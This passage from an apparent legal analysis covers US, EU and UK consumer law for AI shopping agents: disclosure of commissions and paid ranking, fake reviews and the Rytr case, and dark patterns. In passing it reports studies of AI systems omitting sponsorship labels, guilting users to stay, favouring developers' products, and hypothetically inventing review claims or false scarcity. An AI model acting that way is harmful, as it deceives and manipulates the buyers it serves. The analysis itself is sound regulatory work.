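Italy's communications authority, which enforces the DSA there, argued that chatbots with web search were search engines and therefore its responsibility. The Italian competition authority, which enforces consumer law, rejected this in its cases on DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI. It reasoned that a search function the user has to switch on does not turn a chatbot into a search engine. That reasoning is harder to apply to a shopping agent, since searching is most of what it does.

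Classifying agents as search engines would not bring them under Articles 26 and 27, which refer only to online platforms. The largest search engines have other duties, such as keeping a public archive of their advertisements and offering at least one way of ordering results that does not rely on profiling users. A provider deciding what to tell a European buyer today should therefore start with the UCPD, which applies however this dispute ends.

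### The CMA's deal-comparison example

British guidance is more concrete. In the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), one example is a business whose AI agent asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects that business to disclose:

- how much of the market the agent looked at;
- what data it searched;
- any particular limitations in the results;
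- how it ranks the results;
- any links with suppliers.

The results must also be accurate and match what the customer asked for. The CMA wants someone with suitable experience to regularly review the agent's answers and any complaints, and it wants the business to correct the agent's instructions quickly if something is wrong. A business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent.

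For the vacuum cleaner, a suitable disclosure might read: "I compared 14 models at six shops, and could not search Amazon. This seller pays us a commission." The first sentence may matter more to the buyer than the second if a shop that blocks agents has the cheapest offer.

No court has tested these rules on a shopping agent. Applied to the four kinds of link, they probably work out as follows.

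| Link | US | EU | UK, on the CMA's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Disclose, unless nearly all buyers would expect it | Disclose if a higher rate buys a higher position, or if leaving it out would mislead | Disclose as a link with a supplier |
| Sponsored placement | Mark the product as an advertisement, and do not present the ranking as objective | Disclose in every case | Label it, and explain how it affects the ranking |
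| Own product | Disclose, unless the ownership is obvious | Disclose if leaving it out would mislead; include it in the ranking criteria if it affects the order | Disclose as a link with a supplier |
| Checkout fee | Disclose if it affects which sellers the agent favours | Disclose if it affects the order; otherwise probably outside the paid-ranking ban | Disclose as a link with a supplier |

### The proposed rule against "double agents"

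The DFA would go further for agents that can buy. Its Article 26 covers any trader that offers consumers software that can conclude contracts for them, whether a shop's own assistant or an independent agent, except for financial services. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some (for instance those above a certain price) or none.

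Article 26(4)(b) requires an agent to tell the buyer if its provider earns money for suggesting a purchase or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must then ask her to approve the order, even if she chose not to confirm any orders. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report on the proposal by Dolejš, says the aim is to prevent AI agents from becoming "double agents". Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission drew on, considers the provisions on agents the most innovative part of the proposal.

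The rule applies to any payment for proposing a contract, whether or not the payment would matter to buyers or affected the ranking. It also changes which business models are attractive. Lawyers at William Fry point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own within limits its user set, while one funded by commissions would have to ask before every purchase, which they describe as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification.

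Meta plans to charge a fee on every sale that Muse completes. If it does, Muse would have to interrupt users in the EU with a notice before each of those purchases. If nearly all sellers pay the same fee, the notice will be nearly identical each time, and many users will learn to approve it without reading. The requirement might still be useful if providers give up commissions so that their agents can work without interruptions.

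The rule also appears to exclude agents that only give advice, which is what most people use agents for today, because it covers software that can conclude contracts. These agents would still be subject to the rules on hidden advertising and paid ranking, which the DFA carries over from the UCPD. A separate article would require influencers to label each paid post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That article covers traders who use their popularity with an audience, which hardly describes an agent, but a provider could start with those labels when looking for wording that European authorities would accept.

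### What agent providers do now

The largest providers mostly keep advertisements apart from the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared their published policies in May 2026:

- OpenAI may show advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to some users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Its more expensive plans have none.
- Microsoft places advertisements below Copilot's answers, chooses them using the whole conversation, and adds a line explaining how they relate to it.
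- Google includes advertisements by default in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.
- Anthropic promises no advertisements in Claude, no influence by advertisers on its answers and no product placement that the user did not ask for.

Putting advertisements in a separate block makes sponsored placement easy to recognise, but it doesn't reveal commissions or checkout fees, which can influence the answer itself. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, an earlier purchase feature, in September 2025, it charged sellers a fee on each sale and said that products available through the feature would get no preference in the results. But if several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each of them used Instant Checkout, among other factors. OpenAI presented this as a way to make shopping easier, which may well be true, but it also meant that paying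 a fee could improve a seller's position. An EU authority could reasonably ask whether buyers knew this.

An agent can also pick up advertisements that its provider never sold. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, and some of those tools return paid results. For *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026. Only 0.57% showed any sign of advertising, but disclosure on those was poor. Of the 6,499 advertisements the team collected, 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, 30% named the advertiser and 5.5% explained why the tool had selected them. About 42% had no disclosure, and 65% used links that hid their destination.

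Most of these advertisements were ordinary-looking links that earned the tool's operator a commission. Questions that showed an intention to buy produced substantially different links from general questions about the same topic, but the disclosure stayed the same. Pouryousef and colleagues used language models to classify the results and could not confirm payment in each case. Their sample also leaves out servers that require a login, so it gives a lower limit.

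Where labels existed, they reached the agent as text, which the model could repeat or leave out. The experiments with sponsored flights suggest that models often leave it out. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that tools attach a standard set of facts to each paid item, including the advertiser, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The app could then display these facts next to the answer, whatever the model wrote. A provider could also use ordinary program code to disclose its own commissions.

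Fixed notices would also help regulators. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out that regulators will struggle to check disclosures written into answers that differ between users and sessions. They could check a fixed notice by inspecting the code and a sample of screens.

### Whether people notice

Correct labels may still have little effect. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 60 people used a chatbot that put advertisements in its answers and disclosed them with a label modelled on Google's. Only four people clicked the label for more information, another 27 noticed it without clicking, and 29 did not notice it.

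In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning hardly reduced the chatbot's influence. The experiment also tested whether people could identify the books the chatbot had promoted. Their average accuracy score was 18% without labels and 35% with them. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell just as much among those who had seen labels all along as among those who hadn't, as if the labels had not informed them.

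People are much better at recognising that a chatbot favours a brand when they can compare its answer with a neutral one, but a real buyer sees only one answer. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that 91% of 34 participants recognised the favouritism when they saw a biased answer next to a neutral answer to the same question.

The content of a disclosure can matter more than its prominence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political position. Without any disclosure, the chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent notice that it was an AI, which nearly everyone already knew. It fell to 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's goal and instructions, including the instruction to conceal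 that goal.

The shopping equivalent would be to replace the label "Sponsored" with "We told the agent to favour this seller, which pays us". This might work better, but nobody seems to have tested it on purchases. The general warning in the e-book experiment made little difference, perhaps because participants needed to see the specific instructions, or because they cared less about being steered towards a free book than towards a political opinion.

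### Voice answers and purchases nobody approves

If an agent recommends a product aloud, the Endorsement Guides require the disclosure to be spoken too, at a volume and speed that ordinary people can follow. A disclosure such as "The seller pays us a commission" takes about two seconds to say, and the agent should make it before asking whether to order. A notice in the companion app would not be enough.

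Ranking criteria are harder to provide by voice because the UCPD requires them to be easy to reach from the page with the results, and a voice answer has no page. A provider could offer to explain the ranking aloud and send the details to the user's phone. Under EU law, a medium's limits of time and space are relevant to whether an omission is misleading. The outright ban on hidden paid ranking has no such exception, so the agent would still have to mention a payment for position every time.

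If the agent buys without asking, the buyer sees and hears nothing before the purchase. The provider could disclose its commissions at setup, when she decides to delegate. But it could then say only that some sellers pay, and she cannot know which of them will matter months later. The provider could name the seller and the payment on the receipt, but by then the agent has spent her money. The DFA would avoid the problem by requiring her approval whenever the provider has a conflict of interest. Current law has no equivalent rule, so the provider of a commission-funded agent that buys without asking has to rely on the setup notice, which a court could easily find too vague.

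Businesses could also write disclosures for the agent to read. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) suggests that they could supply far more detail than any person would read, and that agents could pick out what matters to each buyer. EU law has begun to move this way, since the DSA requires services to publish their terms in a machine-readable format. An agent could use such disclosures to give less weight to a marketplace's sponsored listings or a reviewer's paid praise. They would help much less with the agent provider's own commissions, because the provider also controls what the agent passes on to the buyer.

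## Fake reviews that an agent reads and repeats

An agent can disclose every commission and still mislead the buyer if the reviews it read were fake. Suppose the seller of the $229 vacuum cleaner has 300 genuine reviews that average 3.9 stars and buys 200 five-star reviews. The average rises to (200 × 5 + 300 × 3.9) ÷ 500, or 4.34. In the ACES experiments, a rise of 0.1 stars offset a price increase of about 25% or more. The agent in this example tells the shopper that "buyers love it", and she orders the vacuum cleaner.

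The seller has broken the law in the US, the EU and the UK. The legal position of the agent's provider is less clear, because lawmakers were thinking of businesses that write, buy or display reviews, and summarizing reviews in the agent's own words is not clearly any of these.

### The US rule on reviews and testimonials

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (16 CFR Part 465) took effect on 21 October 2024. It lists review practices that count as unfair or deceptive under Section 5. It also lets the FTC ask a court to fine a business for a first offence, which Section 5 alone does not.

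The rule treats reviews and testimonials differently. A consumer review is an evaluation that a customer, or someone posing as one, submits to a site or page that hosts such evaluations. A star rating without text counts as a review, but an ordinary Reddit post does not. A testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs or experiences of someone who has used the product. A review can become a testimonial if the business pays for it or features it in its marketing.

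| Section | What a business may not do | Knowledge needed for a breach | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | Write, create or sell fake reviews or testimonials | None stated | None |
| 465.2(b) | Buy fake reviews, or disseminate fake testimonials, about itself or products it sells | Knew or should have known | General invitations to purchasers; merely hosting reviews |
| 465.2(c) | Obtain fake reviews from staff, agents or their close relatives for another company's site | Knew or should have known | Same as for 465.2(b) |
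| 465.4 | Reward reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative | None stated | Rewards for honest reviews of any kind |
| 465.5 | Use reviews or testimonials by insiders who hide their connection | None stated if a manager writes one; knew or should have known for disseminating an insider's testimonial; for requests to staff or relatives, failing to tell them to disclose can be enough | General invitations to purchasers; merely hosting reviews |
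| 465.6 | Present a review site or organisation it controls as independent | None stated | Consumer reviews |
| 465.7 | Suppress reviews by threats or intimidation, or hide negative ones while implying that the display is complete | Knowledge or recklessness for false accusations against reviewers; otherwise none stated | Filters that treat positive and negative reviews alike; reviews it reasonably believes are fake |
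| 465.8 | Buy or sell fake followers, likes or similar signs of influence for commercial use | Knew or should have known | None |

The rule covers AI-written fake reviews, even though it does not mention AI, because they misrepresent that a reviewer exists, used the product or had a certain experience with it. A customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an honest review breaks no rule, and ordinary consumers cannot be liable for what they write.

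An offer can imply that a review must be positive without saying so. FTC staff give the example of a steakhouse that offers customers a $5 coupon for writing about how much they "loved" their visit. Disclosing the coupon does not make the offer lawful. The FTC reasoned that shoppers who look only at the average rating would never see the disclosure, and the same is true of a buyer whose agent reports only the average.

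The ban on falsely independent review sites could apply to some agents directly. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template sent to companies, cites trampoline sellers who also ran supposedly unbiased review sites. The ban also covers any "organization, or entity" that a business controls. If a retailer's shopping agent compared the retailer's own vacuum cleaners with other brands, and the retailer called the agent's opinions independent, the FTC could argue that the retailer had broken this rule.

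Other provisions leave gaps that matter more when software reads the page. According to FTC staff, a site that puts all its five-star reviews first by default does not breach the suppression rule, though it may breach Section 5. An agent that reads only the first page of reviews will miss the complaints that a person could scroll down to find. The ban on fake followers and likes covers only figures that the public uses to judge influence. A consumer group asked the FTC to add hidden engagement figures that affect algorithms, but the FTC declined.

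The FTC also dropped a proposed ban on moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one, because it could not resolve disputes about what "substantially different" meant. A seller could, for example, replace a popular phone case with a vacuum cleaner on the same marketplace page and keep the ratings. The FTC can still pursue such swaps under Section 5, as it did against the supplement maker Bountiful in 2023.

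### Penalties and cases

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the warning letter, and Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) gave the same figure in October 2026. To obtain a penalty, the FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. Showing only that the business should have known the reviews were fake is not enough.

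The seller who knowingly bought 200 reviews meets that test if it also knew about the rule. The maximum penalty is $53,088 if a court treats the whole order as one violation, or $10,617,600 (200 × $53,088) if it treats each review as a violation. The FTC leaves the counting to the courts, which must also consider factors such as the seller's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. A court that counted every review but set the penalty at $1,000 each would order the seller to pay $200,000. The shopper cannot sue under either the rule or Section 5.

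The FTC was slow to start enforcing the rule. By December 2025 it had accused only Growth Cave, a seller of money-making courses, of breaking it, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). On 22 December the agency sent warning letters to ten companies and gave them five business days to explain how they would comply.

In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees, giving customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and running bots that posed as real people on social media. LexBlog reported that the proposed order included a $4 million judgment, partly suspended because the company and its owners could not pay it all. The final order requires them to pay $750,000, according to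 MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. The case also concerned false health claims, so the sum is a poor guide to what fake reviews alone would cost a company.

On 11 May the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties under the rule (FTC, 2026). The company advertised fictitious local businesses, according to National Law Review. Inside Privacy reports that it allegedly created and bought fake reviews and obtained others from employees and family members, and that Minnesota brought a similar case at the same time.

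The largest recent settlement involving reviews is with the fashion retailer Shein, which agreed in November to pay $100 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Shein of misleading customers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The order bans Shein from suppressing negative reviews, and the company admits no liability. D'Innocenzio does not say whether the FTC relied on the review rule or on Section 5 alone.

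In all these 2026 cases, the FTC pursued the business that the reviews promoted, so none of them tested whether a company is liable for repeating fake reviews of someone else's product.

### Stricter duties in the EU and the UK

The UCPD bans two review practices in all circumstances, as it does hidden paid ranking. A trader may not submit false reviews or pay someone else to do so, and may not misrepresent reviews to promote products. The ban on misrepresentation probably also covers moving reviews from one product to another, which the US rule does not cover.

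The other banned practice is claiming, without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to check, that reviews come from people who used or bought the product. The preamble to the 2019 amendments suggests asking reviewers for information that confirms they did. A site that requires an order number would normally have a much stronger case that it took such steps than one that accepts reviews from anyone.

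A trader that gives consumers access to reviews must also say whether it checks that the reviews come from real customers and, if so, how. Leaving this out can be a misleading omission.

The UK rules go further than the US rule by requiring publishers to act against fake reviews. Since April 2025, the DMCC Act has banned traders from writing or commissioning fake reviews, and from commissioning reviews that hide a payment or other reward. The US rule allows a reward if it does not depend on the review's content, although hiding the reward can still breach Section 5.

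The Act also bans publishing reviews without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The ban also covers "consumer review information", meaning any information derived from or influenced by reviews, such as an average rating. In its guidance, the CMA expects publishers to have a clear policy on fake reviews, assess the risk of them, look for suspicious activity, and investigate and act on what they find. How much a publisher must do depends on its size and on the risk.

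Amazon's commitments to the CMA in June 2025, which followed an investigation under the previous law, show what the authority wants from a large marketplace. Amazon agreed to strengthen its detection of fake reviews and of sellers who move reviews between products, and to punish the businesses and reviewers responsible.

### Who answers for "buyers love it"

In the US rule, "disseminate" has its ordinary meaning of spreading or conveying something, but the FTC explains that the word applies only to testimonials. The provision that uses it covers only a business's testimonials about itself or the products it sells, so an independent agent provider that repeats fake reviews of another company's vacuum cleaner probably does not breach it.

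In its explanation of the rule, however, the FTC states in one reply that others who create or disseminate deceptive reviews could be liable under 465.2(a), which bans writing, creating or selling them. But a court would start with the text of the ban, which does not mention dissemination.

A retailer or marketplace with its own agent faces more legal risk, because the FTC counts everything a department store or online marketplace sells as that business's product. If its agent recommends a vacuum cleaner because "buyers love it", the business's liability depends on whether that sentence is a testimonial. The FTC treats reviews that a retailer quotes in an advertisement as testimonials, and the agent's sentence similarly uses customers' experiences to promote a product.

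There are two arguments against this. First, the definition refers to the opinions or experiences of "a consumer", but the agent's sentence describes buyers in general. Second, the ban covers false accounts of what happened when someone used a product, but not false opinions, and loving a vacuum cleaner is an opinion. The second argument fails if the buyers never existed, because the rule separately bans misrepresenting that they do. A retailer should probably assume that the sentence is a testimonial, especially if its agent adds a detail such as "one buyer says it removed every dog hair from her sofa".

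The exception for hosting may not protect a retailer whose software writes new text about reviews, such as "buyers love it". The exception covers the technology that lets consumers see reviews that other consumers submitted. Amazon asked the FTC to include organising and aggregating reviews in the definition of hosting, but the FTC considered Amazon's definition too broad. The FTC did confirm that a host may calculate an average rating, such as 4.34, but this is arithmetic and doesn't involve writing new text.

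An agent can also invent what reviewers said, for example by telling a shopper that "buyers report two hours of battery life" when no review mentions the battery. The ban on creating fake testimonials has no stated knowledge requirement and applies regardless of who sells the product. An independent provider could therefore face more legal risk for one invented sentence than for accurately repeating 200 fake reviews. The FTC would still have to show that the sentence was promotional, which would be easier if the provider earned a commission. To obtain a penalty, the FTC would also have to prove knowledge.

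Section 5 applies to the sentence "Buyers love it" whether or not it is a testimonial. The sentence implies that real buyers praised the product, and if they did not, the claim is false and likely to affect the purchase. The provider can answer that it accurately reported what the site displayed. That answer is stronger if its agent said "reviews on the seller's site average 4.3 stars; we have not checked them", because the buyer then knows where the figure came from and how far to trust it.

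American providers may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others supply. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raised it during the rulemaking. The FTC replied that testimonials on a business's own website about products it sells are advertising, not third-party content. An agent's summary expresses reviewers' praise in words that the provider's software chose, and the courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to such summaries.

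In the EU, a provider's wording can create a duty to check reviews. Telling users that "buyers love it" arguably amounts to claiming that the reviewers bought the product, so a provider that took no reasonable steps to confirm this could break the outright ban. A summary may also count as giving access to reviews, in which case the provider would have to explain how it checks them. If the agent exaggerated the praise to earn a commission, an authority could treat this as misrepresenting reviews to promote a product.

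British law seems to cover an agent's summary of reviews most directly. A statement like "Buyers love it" is information derived from reviews, and the law counts making such information available by any means as publishing it. The agent's provider would therefore need to take its own reasonable steps against fake reviews, even if it neither sells the product nor hosts the reviews. No court has yet confirmed that the law applies this way to an agent's answer to a single user.

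### What a provider should have known

The US rule imposes no general duty to investigate reviews. A business that buys reviews can still be liable if it ignores clear warning signs, and the FTC gives several examples:

- many reviews arrive within a short time;
- reviews appear too soon after purchase to reflect real use;
- reviews describe the wrong product or name the wrong business;
- the named reviewer was never a customer;
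- the language is vague or unnatural, or repeats search terms.

Some consumer groups wanted the FTC to treat the lack of an oversight programme as proof that a business should have known. The FTC refused, but said such a programme could influence whether it brought a case. These standards do not strictly apply to an independent provider that bought no reviews, but a court could borrow them when deciding whether the provider acted reasonably under other laws.

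A shopper who reads five reviews will not see that 200 were posted in one weekend or that a dozen praise a different product, but an agent that reads all 500 can easily detect both. Courts have not decided whether a provider "should have known" everything its software could have detected. The easier the check and the more often people had complained, the harder it would be for the provider to claim that it did not know.

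In its case against Google over radio advertisements, the FTC alleged that Google gave presenters a script praising a phone and refused to supply the phone when asked. The FTC concluded that a business that writes a testimonial needs a reasonable basis for believing it is true of the person giving it. By analogy, a provider whose software writes "buyers say it works on dog hair" should at least have reviews in which buyers say so.

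But a provider has less information than a marketplace, which can see purchase records, account histories and links between reviewers. A single well-written fake may look exactly like an honest review. It would be unreasonable to expect the agent to identify every fake from its wording, so the provider's checks should concentrate on sources and patterns. A sensible minimum would be to:

- prefer sites that confirm purchases and explain how they do it;
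- look for sudden bursts of reviews and reviews of the wrong product;
- compare the rating with ratings on other sites;
- confirm that each statement about reviews matches something a review contains;
- tell the buyer where the rating came from and whether anyone checked it;
- give people a way to report fakes, and act on the reports.

A burst of reviews can have an innocent cause, such as a sale or an email asking every customer for a review. Silently removing those reviews could penalise an honest seller. For the vacuum cleaner, the agent could instead report: "The rating is 4.3 stars, but 200 of the 500 reviews arrived in one weekend. Without them it is 3.9." The shopper can then decide, and the provider avoids making claims about the reviews that it cannot support.

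### The Rytr case

Fake reviews have become easier to write, and in September 2024 the FTC tried to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible. It brought a case against Rytr, whose general AI writing service included a feature called "Testimonial & Review". The case was one of five in "Operation AI Comply", a campaign against deceptive uses of AI (Reed Smith).

The FTC's complaint alleged that Rytr's review-writing feature produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells. The FTC argued that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. It alleged under Section 5 that Rytr gave others the means to deceive consumers, and that offering the feature was itself unfair.

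Rytr settled, and the final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since someone could use any of these to create a false advertisement. He warned that the case risked stifling a "potentially revolutionary technology" early in its development.

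A year later, Ferguson chaired the FTC. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency had to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the day it sent the ten warning letters about fake reviews, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order with the company's consent. According to Inside Privacy, this was the agency's first action under the plan.

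The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

- it supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use;
- its product or service is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use what it supplies to break Section 5.

The FTC found that the complaint had established none of them. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing for its customers, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review that the customer then edited. The complaint contained no allegation that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using them to deceive. The FTC also rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers, or that any injury outweighed the tool's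 benefits.

The lack of evidence that anyone published a fake review was a serious weakness in the original case. Ferguson's comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil maker does not sell a feature for writing reviews or hold records showing that one customer has produced thousands of them. Few people have used enough products to write that many honest reviews, so the records might have justified further investigation even if they did not prove a violation.

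The reversal means the current FTC is unlikely to act against the maker of a general-purpose model merely because the model can write fake reviews. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the reversal as ruling out cases that rely mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a tool. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a service because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

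A model maker could still be liable if it had reason to know what a customer was doing. The third situation would cover a company that keeps serving a client after its abuse team finds the client producing 5,000 reviews in the names of invented buyers and posting them online. Advertising a model as a way to produce convincing customer reviews without customers would also be risky. A later FTC could return to the 2024 approach, and the reversal does not bind courts or state attorneys general. In the UK, the DMCC Act bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews, which could cover a feature like Rytr's.

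The reversal protects shopping agent providers much less than it protects Rytr. Rytr's customers decided whether to publish the text it supplied, whereas a provider delivers its agent's statements directly to the buyer. If the agent falsely says "buyers love it," the FTC does not need to prove that anyone else misused the tool.

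## Interfaces that mislead buyers and their agents

An AI agent may use dark patterns, or manipulative interface designs, on its own user, for instance by telling the woman who wants a vacuum cleaner that "only two are left" when it has no stock figures. A shop may also use them on the agent, which then pays for a warranty she never asked for. Existing law covers much of what an agent does to its user, but it is unclear whether the law also protects her when a shop misleads her agent.

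### Pressure in a conversation

Regulators have mostly dealt with dark patterns on screens, such as a countdown timer that restarts at zero or a grey "no thanks" link beside a bright "yes" button. An agent can achieve the same effect in words. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes that users typed to six companion apps, which offer conversation with an invented character. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as guilt, to keep the user from leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led people to write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. A shopping agent could respond similarly when its user declines a purchase, though the study did not test whether this increases sales.

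General-purpose models also show some of these patterns. *DarkBench* (2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulative reply, including favouring the developer's own products and encouraging the user to treat the model as a friend. It found at least one kind in 48% of cases on average. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that a provider cannot assume its agent is free of dark patterns just because nobody designed any.

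The table applies current law to four things an agent might do while selling the vacuum cleaner.

| What the agent does | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Says "only two left" without any stock figures | Deceptive under Section 5 if it would affect the purchase | Misleading under the UCPD if it would affect the decision; the UCPD bans false time limits outright |
| Asks again after every refusal | Unfair only if it causes substantial injury that the user cannot reasonably avoid | The UCPD bans persistent, unwanted selling by remote media outright |
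| Adds a $60 warranty unless the user objects | Probably deceptive or unfair if she did not knowingly agree | The buyer can reclaim the payment under the CRD |
| Says its job depends on the sale | Deceptive if false and likely to affect her choice | The UCPD bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk |

The last of these bans dates from 2005, when lawmakers had human salespeople in mind. An agent has no job or livelihood, so a provider could argue that the ban does not apply. But an agent's plea that its job is at risk would still be false, and an authority could treat it as a misleading or aggressive practice instead. Aggressive practices include "undue influence", which means using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. A provider whose agent knows her budget and her worries, and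 handles most of her shopping, may hold such power.

Under the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD), a trader needs the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price, such as a charge for a warranty, and a default that she has to reject does not count as consent. This rule does not apply if the agent preselects a $249 vacuum cleaner when a $199 one would do, because the $249 is the main price and there is no extra payment to reclaim. An authority would have to show that the presentation was misleading.

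### US law on subscriptions and unwanted purchases

Section 5 applies to design as well as to false statements. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC alleged that confusing button placement led players to buy things by accident. An approval screen would raise the same problem if one tap both opened the product details and placed the order.

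Subscriptions have a law of their own. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online offers in which a customer's silence counts as agreement to keep paying, such as a free trial that becomes a paid plan. The business must:

- disclose all the material terms clearly, in text, before it obtains the customer's billing information;
- get her express informed consent before charging her;
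- give her a simple way to stop the charges.

The first duty causes two problems for agents. ROSCA requires the terms to be in text, so an agent that sells a filter subscription by voice also needs to show them on a screen. The terms must also come before the card details are collected, but an agent with a built-in wallet already holds those details before any offer appears. The safest course is to show the terms of each subscription and then ask the buyer to enter the card again, or at least confirm it. Under ROSCA, unlike Section 5 alone, the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first offence.

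The largest case under ROSCA concerned Amazon Prime, the retailer's delivery and streaming subscription. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent. Shoppers had trouble finding how to check out without Prime. To cancel, subscribers had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad" after the long Greek epic. In September 2025 the judge ruled before trial that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms.

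Amazon settled for $2.5 billion a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, capped at $51 each. Amazon must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which makes refusing sound foolish. An AI agent that responds to a refusal with "so you'd rather pay for delivery?" uses the same technique, although the order binds only Amazon.

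The FTC had tried to turn these principles into a general rule. Its "click to cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required businesses to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. It would also have stopped them from making a customer talk to a chatbot in order to cancel, unless she had signed up through one. On 8 July 2025, days before businesses had to comply fully, a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because the FTC had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives required for any rule likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The court did not decide whether the rule itself was good. Early in 2026 the agency started again by asking the public whether and how it should regulate subscriptions. This first step in a long procedure imposes no duties, so ROSCA remains the main federal law.

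State laws are often stricter. Since July 2025, California has required a business that responds to an online cancellation with a discount or a warning about lost benefits to show a prominent "click to cancel" link at the same time. An agent that offers half price to a customer who is trying to cancel would therefore have to display the link next to its offer. California's privacy law goes further and treats consent obtained through dark patterns as invalid, but it applies to choices about personal data, not purchases. Massachusetts and Minnesota also introduced new subscription rules in 2025. A provider that operates nationwide will probably find it simplest to build for the strictest state.

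### What EU and UK law covers now

The UCPD contains no general ban on dark patterns, so authorities have to fit each design into its rules on misleading, aggressive or unprofessional conduct. Those rules apply to a chat as much as to a web page. The Court of Justice has read them broadly, holding in 2021 that advertisements shown among the messages in people's email inboxes could count as persistent and unwanted solicitation, even though they were not sent as emails. By the same reasoning, the rules could also cover unrequested sales messages from an agent if they are frequent enough.

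Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission relied on this ban in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including selling the blue checkmark that users took as proof of identity.

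Article 25 of the DSA will seldom help a shopper. It applies only to online platforms, and an agent may not count as one because how the DSA classifies agents is still disputed. Small platforms are exempt. Article 25 also excludes any practice that the UCPD or EU data protection law already covers. The UCPD covers nearly everything a trader does to sell to consumers, so most dark patterns in shopping fall outside Article 25 even when a platform uses them. A separate rule for financial services, in force since June 2026, could apply to an agent that sells insurance along with a product.

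The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Overpaying by $50 is very unlikely to count as significant harm. The law firm Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play* notes that chatbots otherwise face only minimal obligations under the Act.

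In the UK, the DMCC Act bans false time limits and other pressure tactics, and the CMA has started to use it against interface design. In November 2025 it opened investigations into the furniture retailer Wayfair, over whether its sales ended when it said they would, and into Appliances Direct and Marks Electrical, over whether they automatically added optional services to customers' orders. A provider whose agent misstated when a sale would end or automatically added optional services could expect similar scrutiny.

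### The DFA's general ban and its blacklist

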